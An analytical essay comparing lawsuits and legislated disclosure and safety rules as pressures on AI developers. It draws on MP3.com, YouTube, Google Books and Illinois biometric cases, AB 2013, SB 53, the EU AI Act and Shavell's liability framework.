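The report also warned investors about new suits from independent labels and music publishers. A court can sometimes bar a defendant that has fully litigated an issue and lost from arguing it again, even against a different plaintiff. MP3.com said it might be able to contest only the amount of damages in the later cases. An AI developer that took a fair use defence to final judgment and lost would run the same risk with every other copyright owner, which is another reason to settle early.

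The lawsuit ended MP3.com's unlicensed service, but the service returned in December 2000 with licences from all five groups. MP3.com paid them a fee when a customer added a recording and a royalty when the customer played it. In 2001, Vivendi Universal, the last plaintiff's parent company, agreed to buy MP3.com, as Hits Daily Double's *Vivendi Universal to Buy MP3* reported.

Later companies designed their services around the ruling. When Amazon and Google launched online music lockers in 2011, they made customers upload their own files. Apple bought licences that year, which let it give customers access to a master copy, as MP3.com had done. Congress never passed a bill introduced in 2000 to legalise services like MP3.com's.

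### YouTube's matching system

Viacom, which owned MTV and Paramount, sued YouTube and its owner Google in March 2007, alleging that users had uploaded more than 150,000 of its clips and claiming at least $1 billion. YouTube relied on the safe harbour for online services in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. To qualify, a company that hosts users' material must, among other conditions, remove infringing items when owners report them and have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. Under the statute, protection does not depend on monitoring the service for infringement.

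In October 2007 YouTube launched the copyright monitoring system now called Content ID. A copyright owner supplies a copy of a film or song, and the software makes a digital fingerprint of it and compares every new upload with that fingerprint. When the software finds a match, the owner can block the video, track its audience or take a share of the advertising revenue.

Viacom's suit was probably not the only reason YouTube built Content ID. YouTube had been working on audio matching before the suit, and it wanted licensing deals with studios and record labels. But Content ID also limited Viacom's claim, because Viacom did not seek damages for the period after the system was in place.

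YouTube won in the trial court in 2010. The Second Circuit revived the case in 2012 because a jury might find that YouTube had known about specific infringing clips. YouTube won again in 2013, and the parties settled in March 2014, reportedly without payment.

Content ID outlasted the lawsuit by more than a decade. YouTube said it had paid copyright owners $12 billion through the system by the end of 2024, so both sides have a financial reason to keep it. The system also causes problems for people who upload videos. In the first half of 2021, owners made more than 722 million claims through Content ID. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of them and won roughly 60 per cent of the disputes, so about 2.2 million claims were wrong or not worth defending. Software that recognises a clip cannot tell whether using it is fair, and most uploaders never get a ruling from a judge.

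In the United States, the Copyright Office concluded in 2020 that the safe harbour had come to disadvantage copyright owners, but Congress did not change it. The European Union went further in 2019, requiring large platforms to make their best efforts to keep out works that owners have identified. Legislators had seen from YouTube's system that this was technically possible.

### The settlement over Google Books

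Google began scanling library books in 2004 so that people could search them and see short extracts. Authors and publishers sued in 2005. Google later estimated that it could owe more than $3 billion if it lost, which corresponds to the $750 minimum for each of about four million books.

In October 2008 Google and the plaintiffs announced a $125 million settlement. Owners of books that Google had already scanned would receive at least $45 million in total, and $34.5 million would pay for a registry to find owners and distribute money. In return, Google could sell access to complete out-of-print books unless the owner objected, and would keep 37 per cent of the revenue. The plaintiffs had sued over scanning and snippets, but the settlement would also have licensed a new business covering most of the books published in the twentieth century.

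Judge Denny Chin rejected a revised version of the Google Books settlement in March 2011, saying it would "simply go too far". He objected partly because a class action is meant to resolve claims over what a defendant has done, and this deal would have authorised future sales that the plaintiffs had never sued over. It would also have given Google permission to use copyrighted books unless their owners objected, although copyright owners normally keep all their rights without having to act.

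The objection mattered most for orphan works, books whose owners nobody can find, because those owners were unlikely to hear of the deal and object to it. Only Google could have sold these books, since a rival would have had to copy millions of books, get sued and obtain a similar settlement. Chin therefore thought that Congress should decide who may use unclaimed books and on what terms. Congress can weigh the interests of people who are not in court and write rules that apply to every company, while a judge reviewing a settlement can only approve or reject it. He suggested that many of his concerns would ease if the settlement covered only owners who chose to join.

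The parties never agreed on such a deal. The publishers settled separately in 2012. In 2013 Chin ruled that Google's scanning and snippets were fair use. The Second Circuit agreed in October 2015 in an opinion by Judge Leval, who had given the lecture on dicta. Google kept its search service without paying the authors who had sued, but it never opened its planned library of out-of-print books. The Senate had passed an orphan works bill in 2008, but the House did not, and Congress has still not passed one.

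Chin's opinion helps explain why a class settlement is a poor way to license books for future AI training. The *Bartz* settlement avoided his main objection because it covered only past conduct.

### Faces and fingerprints in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to give notice and get written consent before they collect a person's fingerprint or face scan. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless one, without proving any harm beyond the violation itself.

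In 2015 Illinois users sued Facebook over a feature that recognised faces in photos and suggested whom to tag. Judge James Donato in San Francisco certified a class of up to 6.9 million people. At one violation per person, statutory damages would have been between $6.9 billion and $34.5 billion. The Ninth Circuit upheld certification in 2019, and in January 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $550 million. Donato refused to approve the deal, questioning why the class should accept so much less than the statute allowed. In response, the parties raised the settlement by $100 million to $650 million, without any ruling on whether Facebook had broken the law.

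The settlement required Facebook to turn face recognition off by default and, unless class members consented otherwise, to delete their face templates, the numerical descriptions it used to recognise them. In November 2021, eight months after final approval, Facebook went further and announced that it would shut the system down worldwide and delete the templates of more than a billion people. The company cited public concern and unclear regulation. It was also under a 2019 Federal Trade Commission order that covered face recognition, and Frances Haugen's leaks had just brought it weeks of bad publicity. The lawsuit was probably an important cause of the shutdown, but not the only one.

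The shutdown did not remove liability for past use of the feature. Texas sued over it three months later and settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. The company, by then renamed Meta, partly reversed the change in October 2024, when it began testing face recognition again to detect scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces and to help users recover their accounts.

Companies that had not been sued also reacted to the Illinois law. Sony did not sell its Aibo robot dog, which recognises its owners' faces, in Illinois. In 2018 Google excluded Illinois users from a feature that matched selfies with museum portraits. These decisions are good evidence that the risk of liability under a statute can change products without a lawsuit, though both companies withheld the product or feature from Illinois instead of asking users there for consent.

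The amounts at stake rose sharply in February 2023, when the Illinois Supreme Court decided *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* White Castle, a hamburger chain, had required employees to scan their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use its computers, and according to the complaint did not seek their consent until 2018. Justice Rochford (2023) wrote for four of the seven justices that every scan was a separate violation, because the system had to capture the fingerprint each time to compare it with the stored copy. The three dissenters argued that an employee loses control of a fingerprint only once, when the employer first obtains it.

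White Castle estimated that damages for 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion, or about $1.8 million each. At $5,000 per violation, that is about 360 scans or transmissions per worker.

The court had to decide only when a claim arises, but Rochford added two remarks that this question did not require. She wrote that damages appeared to be discretionary, so a trial judge could set an award that deterred violations without destroying the business. She also "respectfully" suggested that the legislature make its intentions about damages clear. A defence lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023) called that suggestion unusual for a court and thought it might prompt an amendment.

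In October 2022 a federal jury found that the railway BNSF had violated Illinois's biometric privacy law 45,600 times, which led to an award of $228 million, or $5,000 per violation. In June 2023 the trial judge set the award aside and ordered a new trial on damages, relying on the Illinois Supreme Court's view that damages under the law are discretionary. BNSF then settled for $75 million.

The legislature responded in less than eighteen months. ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively* explains that an amendment effective from 2 August 2024 limits each person to one recovery, however many times a company scans the same finger in the same way. Under that limit, White Castle's workers could have claimed at most $47.5 million. White Castle settled that year for about $9.4 million.

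Until then, the larger figures encouraged more lawsuits. McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Supreme Court Denies Rehearing of BIPA Claim Accrual Ruling* quotes the dissenters' statement that filings had reportedly risen 65 per cent in the two months after the decision. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* says that plaintiffs' lawyers used the threat of "annihilative damages" to raise their settlement demands. Both firms represent companies, but the size of the figures makes their account plausible.

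On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit applied the new limit to pending cases. It reasoned that the amendment changed only the remedy, not the standard of liability, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). Companies in Illinois must still obtain consent before they scan a finger. Defendants that had settled when the threat was greatest paid to avoid a risk that the legislature later removed, while those that held out benefited from the change.

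### Threatened damages and actual payments

| Dispute | Largest figure discussed | What the defendant paid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and MP3.com | $250 million at the judge's rate | $50 million in damages | 20% |
| Viacom and YouTube | $1 billion | Reportedly nothing | 0% |
| Authors and Google Books | More than $3 billion | Nothing to the authors who sued | 0% |
| Illinois users and Facebook | $34.5 billion | $650 million | 1.9% |
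| Workers and White Castle | $17 billion | $9.4 million | 0.06% |
| Authors and Anthropic (*Bartz*) | $72.4 billion | $1.5 billion | 2.1% |

The maximum damages were a poor guide to what companies paid. MP3.com paid the largest share of its maximum, and it was the only one of these defendants that had already lost on liability and wilfulness. The other companies could still hope to win or to persuade a court to reduce the award.

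A company's size mattered at least as much as the sum. MP3.com's $170 million charge was more than two-thirds of its market value at the end of the year, and the company was soon taken over. Facebook's $650 million settlement was less than 1 per cent of its 2020 revenue.

These are well-known cases, so they probably overstate how often lawsuits change products. They also leave out companies that dropped an idea after reading about MP3.com, and nobody can count those companies.

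### Why a trained model is harder to correct

MP3.com could switch off the labels' music in 12 days because each recording was a separate file. YouTube can delete a video, and Facebook could delete the template it stored for each face. A language model stores what it learns from all its training texts in the same weights, so the only sure way to remove a novel is to retrain the model without it.

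A developer has a weaker bargaining position if it cannot remove the plaintiffs' work from a model without retraining it. Suppose a model cost $400 million to train and the plaintiffs' books made up a thousandth of the text. A licence for the books might have cost $5 million before training. If the plaintiffs could get an order to withdraw the model, the developer would rationally pay up to the full cost of retraining, plus lost sales, to avoid it. MP3.com faced a smaller version of this problem, since it could remove one label's recordings and keep the rest of its service running.

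Judges have reasons not to order a developer to stop using a model. The trial judge in *Sony* rejected an injunction because it would also have stopped lawful recording. In a 2006 patent case against eBay, the Supreme Court held that a winning plaintiff does not automatically get an injunction and must show, among other things, that money would not be an adequate remedy. A developer that loses over training is therefore more likely to owe money than to lose its model. A regulator can order a company to delete algorithms, as the Federal Trade Commission did with Everalbum, but Everalbum was a small photo app.

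Facebook's shutdown is the closest earlier case because it involved both personal records and a trained system. The company deleted the templates, which stopped it from recognising people who had not agreed to it. But it kept DeepFace, the software that produced the templates, along with what that software had learned from users' photos. Facebook's researchers had trained the original version, described in a 2014 paper, on 4.4 million labelled photos of about 4,000 users. Anthropic's destruction of its pirated files also left its models unchanged.

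Training data is also much harder to license. MP3.com could legalise most of its service by signing contracts with five music groups and an agency for music publishers. The rights to books and web pages belong to millions of people, many of whom nobody can trace, and Chin refused to accept a class action in place of their consent.

Developers regularly replace their models, however. Leaving a disputed source out of the next training run costs far less than retraining the current model, so a lawsuit can change future models even if it doesn't change the current one. Suno agreed to something similar when it promised Warner that it would launch licensed models and retire the old ones. A dropped source could still influence a new model, because developers often train new models partly on text that older ones wrote. The source's owner would find that influence very hard to prove.

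## How pressure from courts compares with legislated rules

A court usually deals with one defendant's conduct after the fact. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that cover much of the same conduct in advance and apply to every developer within their scope. These laws mostly require developers to publish or report information. The penalties in the American laws are much smaller than what a copyright or injury claim can cost.

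### The rules and their penalties

| Rule | Main duties | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | Publish a summary of training data | 1 January 2026 | $2,500 per violation, under a separate law |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Publish a training summary on an official template; adopt a copyright policy | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
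| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Set up an internal safety team; hire an outside auditor | By 31 December 2026 | None, because it is voluntary |

AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 that Californians can use, whether or not they pay, under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3111*. A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website, covering twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when collection took place. The law has no minimum company size and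 exempts only a few security, aviation and defence systems, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The EU rule is more specific. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a form that every provider of a general-purpose model must fill in. Providers must list, among other things, the top 10 per cent of the domain names they scraped, or 5 per cent for small companies, according to PYMNTS. They also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right. A machine-readable opt-out therefore has legal force in Europe, whereas Judge Stein in New York treated a robots.txt file as only a request.

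California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern safety. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties. RAISE shortens the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours. The New York legislature passed penalties of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before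 signing the bill in December 2025.

In September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the Trump administration uses for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors will apply, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

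Congress could override the state laws but has been reluctant to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the draft would override some state laws, and safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the override clause because its wording was not precise enough.

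### The constitutional challenge to AB 2013

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argued that the law compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. A state that regulates commercial speech normally has to pass intermediate scrutiny, which means showing that its rule directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which is much harder for a state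 to pass. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", because evidence might later show that high-level summaries are of little use.

That remark matters because developers write the summaries themselves. Vague summaries make it harder for California to prove that the law helps consumers, so minimal compliance across the industry could strengthen xAI's constitutional argument.

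The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, Popular AI reported. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains how the ruling could affect more than training data. If the judges apply strict scrutiny, companies could use the ruling against SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten those laws much less. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who helped file a brief for California's side, thought the state would probably win.

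### What the published summaries reveal

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is only a few paragraphs long and covers all the company's systems together. OpenAI lists its sources as public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic (AI-generated) data. It gives the quantity as "trillions of tokens" and acknowledges that some of the data may be under copyright. OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018, the year its staff downloaded books from LibGen, but the summary does not mention books.

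OpenAI had to answer more precise questions for the EU in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The form shows that the model trained on more than ten trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and three of its own earlier models that generated synthetic data. It also uses a US government list of notorious piracy sites when deciding which websites to exclude. In past years that list has included LibGen.

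Three answers are less informative:

- Asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rightsholders, OpenAI ticked neither "yes" nor "no" but "other", and described "broad partnerships" that may include rights to display content and access to unpublished archives.
- Asked for the most relevant domain names, it listed types of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals".
- It gave the crawling period as about March 2013 to May 2026 and named only its own crawler, GPTBot. But OpenAI was founded in 2015 and announced GPTBot in 2023, so somebody else probably collected the earliest pages.

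The lawsuits may partly explain why OpenAI answered "other" to the question about licences. A "yes" would have given the publishers suing it another document to cite as evidence of a market for training licences, and a "no" would have been hard to reconcile with its purchase of part of the Associated Press archive. But "other" is also defensible because the partnerships cover more than training.

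Anthropic's AB 2013 summary is longer than OpenAI's. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston compared Anthropic's summary with the statute and with what was already public. Anthropic described its training data as "billions of tokens", although Meta had trained a 2024 model on 15 trillion. It referred readers to its model reports for the dates of collection, but the report Johnston checked, for Claude Opus 4.7, did not give them. The summary attributes the data mainly to web crawling and commercial suppliers, and does not mention the millions of print books that Anthropic had bought and scanned or the pirated books it had downloaded. Johnston also ran the summary through an AI detector, which classified all of it as machine-written. The use of AI matters less than the omissions, since a company can write an accurate summary with AI.

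Anthropic could answer that the statute requires only a high-level summary, and that it never used the pirate libraries to train a model it released commercially. But Judge Alsup found that Anthropic had trained on the print books, so those are harder to explain unless the company counts its scanning contractors as commercial suppliers.

The early summaries probably influenced later ones. Goodwin (2026) told clients in January that many developers had been waiting for the leading companies to publish first and would probably copy their approach. A brief summary that no regulator challenges can therefore become the industry standard, much as the *Bartz* payment became a reference price that no court had set.

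European summaries have the same weakness despite the template. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* later found 80 summaries and again criticised them as vague and incomplete. The template is part of the problem. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that companies could not tell whether its reference to the top 10 per cent of domains applied to each type of content or to the total.

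Discovery yields much more detailed information than legislated disclosures do. In September 2026, Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reported on a hearing in which Meta had identified nine magazine issues that it had used in training. The plaintiffs complained that nine issues over 17 years could not be the full list, and the judge called the number "rather fanciful". Neither AB 2013 nor the EU template asks for a list of individual issues.

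### Three reasons disclosure laws fall short

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at Stanford (2026) try to explain why disclosure laws disappoint by identifying three gaps between the laws' aims and their effects.

Shen and colleagues call the first problem the specification gap, meaning that a law requires information that cannot achieve its purpose. A novelist who wants to protect her copyright needs to know whether a particular book is in the training data. Neither AB 2013 nor the EU rule requires what the paper calls membership access, a service that tells people whether a document they submit is in the data. A general admission that some data may be under copyright only confirms what she could have guessed.

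The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what companies do. AB 2013, California's law on training data disclosure, names no agency to enforce it. Private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties, and they can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure, which is much harder to show than a loss from the copying. Shen and colleagues compare this with food labels, the model for many transparency proposals. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 per cent of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but it later stopped random checks. Training data is harder to check than vitamin content because a model can learn from a text without ever repeating it.

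Even accurate summaries of training data may change nothing, a problem known as the impact gap. Consumers may not read or understand them, and if every developer trains on the whole web, nobody can switch to a more careful one. Companies may also comply in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. When the United States required labels for sesame, an allergen, some food makers added it to their products and listed it, because that was safer than promising its absence. Similarly, a developer that says it "may" have used copyrighted data runs little risk of making a false statement, whatever it used.

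The criticism of AB 2013 is convincing on enforcement and copyright but weaker as a criticism of disclosure in general. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives its template the more modest aim of helping rightsholders judge what types of content a provider used and whether it respected the conditions for data mining. OpenAI's EU summary partly achieves this. Shen and colleagues also accept that journalists, researchers and litigants can use details that ordinary consumers would ignore, and recommend writing the rules for those groups.

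### The size of the incentives

The maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz* equals the maximum for 1,500 violations. The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, which would equal the settlement for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

Shen and colleagues argue that developers may rationally choose to break a disclosure law when compliance would expose them to copyright claims. Suppose a developer trained on 100,000 registered books from a pirate library, a claim worth $310 million at the *Bartz* rate. If the developer publishes a vague summary and California counts each of the twelve topics as one violation, the penalty is

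12 × $2,500 = $30,000

The developer saves money by staying vague if naming the library would raise its chance of paying the authors by more than about one in ten thousand.

An EU fine changes the calculation, because a developer with $10 billion in revenue could owe up to $300 million. If it expects a 10 per cent chance of the maximum fine, being vague has an expected cost of $30 million. Naming the library is then cheaper as long as it raises the chance of paying damages or a settlement by less than about 10 percentage points. Most developers with something to hide would probably still expect naming it to add more risk than that.

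The $30,000 figure depends on how a judge counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the Unfair Competition Law and a related statute. The trial judge had counted more than 200,000 violations at $1,250 each. If a court counted each Californian who used a chatbot without a proper summary as a separate violation, the total could be far higher than $30,000, but no court has applied that method to AB 2013.

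The dates on OpenAI's European documents suggest that the prospect of fines influences the company more than the legal duty alone. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the duty to publish a summary of training content already applied to new models. The first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission could start imposing fines. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July. OpenAI finished the summary for GPT-6 Astra the day before it released the model.

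Larger sums do not always produce better incentives, however, and neither copyright damages nor SB 53's penalties closely match the harm. Copyright damages depend on the number of works, and the *Bartz* payment was far more than the books would have cost. SB 53's penalties depend on the number and severity of violations, but the cap is $1 million even for a violation that hides a risk to thousands of lives.

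### Shavell's four tests

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, proposed a way to choose between the two kinds of pressure in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability makes a company pay after it causes harm, and regulation tells it what to do beforehand. Shavell compared them on four points:

1. **Knowledge.** If the company understands the risk and the cost of reducing it better than a regulator does, liability works better, because the company can choose its own precautions.
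2. **Ability to pay.** If the harm could exceed the company's assets, liability deters too little, because the company cannot lose more than it has.
3. **Likelihood of a suit.** If victims are scattered, cannot trace the cause or find out too late, the company may never pay, and regulation works better.
4. **Cost.** Liability is usually cheaper to run, since courts deal only with the cases in which harm occurs, whereas a regulator spends money on everyone.

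Applied to three kinds of harm from AI, the tests favour different tools:

| Test | Pirated books | Harm to one user | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Lawsuits | Mostly lawsuits | Mixed |
| Ability to pay | Lawsuits, except for small developers | Lawsuits, except for small developers | Rules |
| Likelihood of a suit | Depends on disclosure | Lawsuits for deaths, rules for lesser harms | Rules |
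| Cost | Mixed | Mixed | Rules |

A developer knows where it got its books and what lawful copies would cost, so it does not need a regulator to tell it how to avoid piracy. Large developers can pay damages, but a small one may respond too weakly to the threat of a suit because it can lose only what it has. Suppose a start-up worth $200 million could license a collection for $50 million, or pirate it and face a 10 per cent chance of owing $1.5 billion. The expected award is $150 million, but the start-up's own expected loss is only $20 million, so piracy looks cheaper.

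The main weakness of lawsuits over books is that owners often do not know their books were copied. In *Bartz*, the owners learned most of the facts only after suing. A law requiring developers to answer queries about individual books would fix this, and no regulator would have to decide what fair use allows.

The cost comparison between litigation and legislation is less clear. Lawyers took a modest share of the *Bartz* fund, but The New York Times has spent tens of millions of dollars without a ruling on fair use. Publishing a summary costs each company very little, but it also achieves much less.

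When a chatbot harms an individual user, the company is better placed than a regulator to fix the problem. It can read its own logs, test its safeguards and change them within weeks, while a regulator would struggle to write detailed rules for conversations about suicide that stayed sensible as models changed. This favors liability over detailed rules, and OpenAI introduced parental controls soon after the Raine suit, which fits this argument. But families normally sue only after a death or a severe breakdown. Someone who becomes mildly dependent on a chatbot, or takes slightly worse medical advice from it, has little reason to hire a lawyer, even if millions of others are in the same position.

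Developers also differ in their ability to pay damages. OpenAI can afford to settle dozens of cases, whereas Character Technologies has filed for bankruptcy. Regulation is better suited than lawsuits to small, widespread harms and to companies with few assets. California's SB 243, signed a year after Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, combines the two. It requires companion chatbot operators to follow a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

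Suppose a criminal uses a model to develop a weapon that starts a pandemic. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. If the yearly chance of a similar disaster is one in 10,000, the expected cost to society is $1.6 billion a year. A developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than its whole value, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $500 million a year would be worth the cost to society but not to the developer.

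Even the $100 million depends on the victims winning. They would have to trace the weapon to a particular model and persuade a court to hold the developer liable for a stranger's crime. Managers might still be more cautious than the calculation implies, because they would lose their jobs and reputations along with the company.

Knowledge is more evenly divided between developers and governments here. Developers know most about their models, but governments hold secret information about weapons and the people who seek them. Regulation is also relatively cheap because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Courts have little experience with such risks. Yu and Hutson searched for federal opinions about certifying AI systems as safe and found none. They doubted that courts were equipped to create general safety certifications.

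Shavell's analysis therefore supports legislated rules most strongly for catastrophic risks, where the American penalties are lowest relative to the harm. SB 53 leaves each company to write its own safety framework and mainly requires the company to publish and follow it. That may suit a field where regulators know less than developers about how models work, but it does little to solve the problem that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. A minimum safety standard or compulsory insurance would address that problem directly.

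Shavell concluded that it is often best to use both legislated rules and liability, with rules setting a minimum and liability encouraging companies to do more where they know the minimum is not enough. On that view, a company that follows the rules should still be liable if it ignored a danger they did not cover.

### Who should make the rules

Using lawsuits to regulate an industry has been controversial since the American states sued the tobacco companies in the 1990s. Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, wrote in 1999 that the era of regulation through litigation had just begun. A year later he criticised such suits for bypassing the democratic process.

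*Regulation through Litigation* (2002), a volume edited by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, collects criticisms of using lawsuits to regulate. The tobacco companies agreed in 1998 to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to limit their advertising. They recovered the money by raising cigarette prices, so the agreement worked much like a tax, although no legislature had voted for one. An agency that writes a rule normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and justify the costs. Lawyers who negotiate a settlement need only satisfy the other side and perhaps a judge. Because they represent their clients, they may neglect smokers, rival companies or anyone else affected by the terms.

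Meta's settlement over teenagers affects users and rival companies that had no say in its terms. Regulators may also obtain more from a settlement than a legislature could lawfully impose. Meta, for example, gave up free-speech defences of the kind that xAI is raising against a law requiring a short summary of training data.

Defenders of litigation reply that the realistic alternative is often no rule at all. The Senate blocked a national tobacco bill in June 1998, five months before the states settled. Critics can interpret that vote as a democratic decision against the bill's terms, but people harmed by smoking still had legal claims, and judges have to decide the claims brought to them. The law professor Wendy Wagner argues in *When All Else Fails* (2007) that companies know far more than agencies about the dangers of their products and have reasons to keep that knowledge to themselves,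 and that discovery can force them to share it. The contrast between the AB 2013 summaries and the documents from *Bartz* and *Kadrey* supports her argument in the case of training data.

The objection is weakest against copyright rulings. Congress wrote fair use into the statute in 1976 as open-ended factors for judges to apply, so a judge who decides whether training is fair is doing what Congress asked. The objection is stronger against a settlement that creates detailed duties no statute mentions, and stronger still if those duties affect people outside the case. State attorneys general who negotiate settlements are at least mostly elected, unlike the private lawyers who negotiate class settlements.

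Legislatures can also override the results of litigation. In 2005 Congress barred most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products, after dozens of cities had sued. In 2024 Illinois reduced the damages available under its biometric privacy law. Both changes took years, and in the meantime defendants paid for their defence and sometimes settled claims that the legislature later restricted.

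### How statutes and lawsuits affect each other

Copyright owners can use a training summary to decide whom to sue. A website owner who sees Common Crawl listed in OpenAI's EU summary can check the archive's public index for pages from the site. A match does not prove that GPT-6 Astra trained on those pages, because OpenAI filters the data and does not identify which releases of the archive it used. But it may be enough to start a lawsuit, as developers' references to Books3 were, and discovery can then show whether the model trained on the pages.

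In December 2025, a representative of OpenAI urged California lawmakers not to make companies tell copyright owners whether their works were in the training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would require this disclosure. As introduced, it would let an owner who does not receive the required information sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater. If 100,000 owners each won a suit over one violation, the developer would owe at least $100 million. AB 412 would therefore close much of the enforcement gap with the same method that makes copyright suits expensive, which is to set minimum damages that add up across many claims.

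An honest summary of its training data can also benefit a developer, because publicly naming the sources lets it argue that the three-year limit on copyright claims started to run that day. A summary that lists only "publicly available data" probably would not support that argument.

Safety statutes affect injury suits through the law of negligence. A company that follows a safety law can offer its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, though a jury may decide that a careful company would have done more. Breaking the law can count against the company more than compliance counts in its favor. In California, a court presumes negligence if a company violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute was meant to protect that kind of victim from that kind of harm. SB 53 addresses catastrophes, so it would probably help the victims of a large attack more than the family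 of one chatbot user who was harmed.

SB 53 frameworks may also become standards that courts use to judge a developer. If a company promises to test every model for a certain danger and then skips the test, it has broken the statute, and an injured person can cite the framework as evidence of what the company considered careful. Developers can reduce that risk by promising less, and lawsuits may have a similar effect on voluntary safety reports. The White House Accord has no statutory penalty, but the FTC or a state can still treat a broken public promise as deception. The new auditors' reports could also become evidence, unless lawyers find a way to keep them privileged.

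California's SB 53 limits what plaintiffs can learn from incident reports. It exempts the reports from public records requests, and from 2027 the state's emergency services office will publish only anonymised summaries. A plaintiff would have to sue first and then ask the developer for its copy. The exemption makes candid reporting less risky for companies, but it also keeps the details from people who might have been harmed.

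Federal legislation could do the most to change the balance between court pressure and legislated rules. A federal law overriding state AI laws would not affect authors' and publishers' copyright suits, which rest on federal law. Injury suits are more exposed because they rest mainly on state law. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked patients' state claims about its safety. A year later it held that federal approval of a drug's label did not block a state claim that the warning was inadequate. The rulings differed mainly because Congress had expressly overridden state requirements for devices but not for prescription drugs. The wording of a federal AI law could therefore decide whether families can keep suing chatbot companies.
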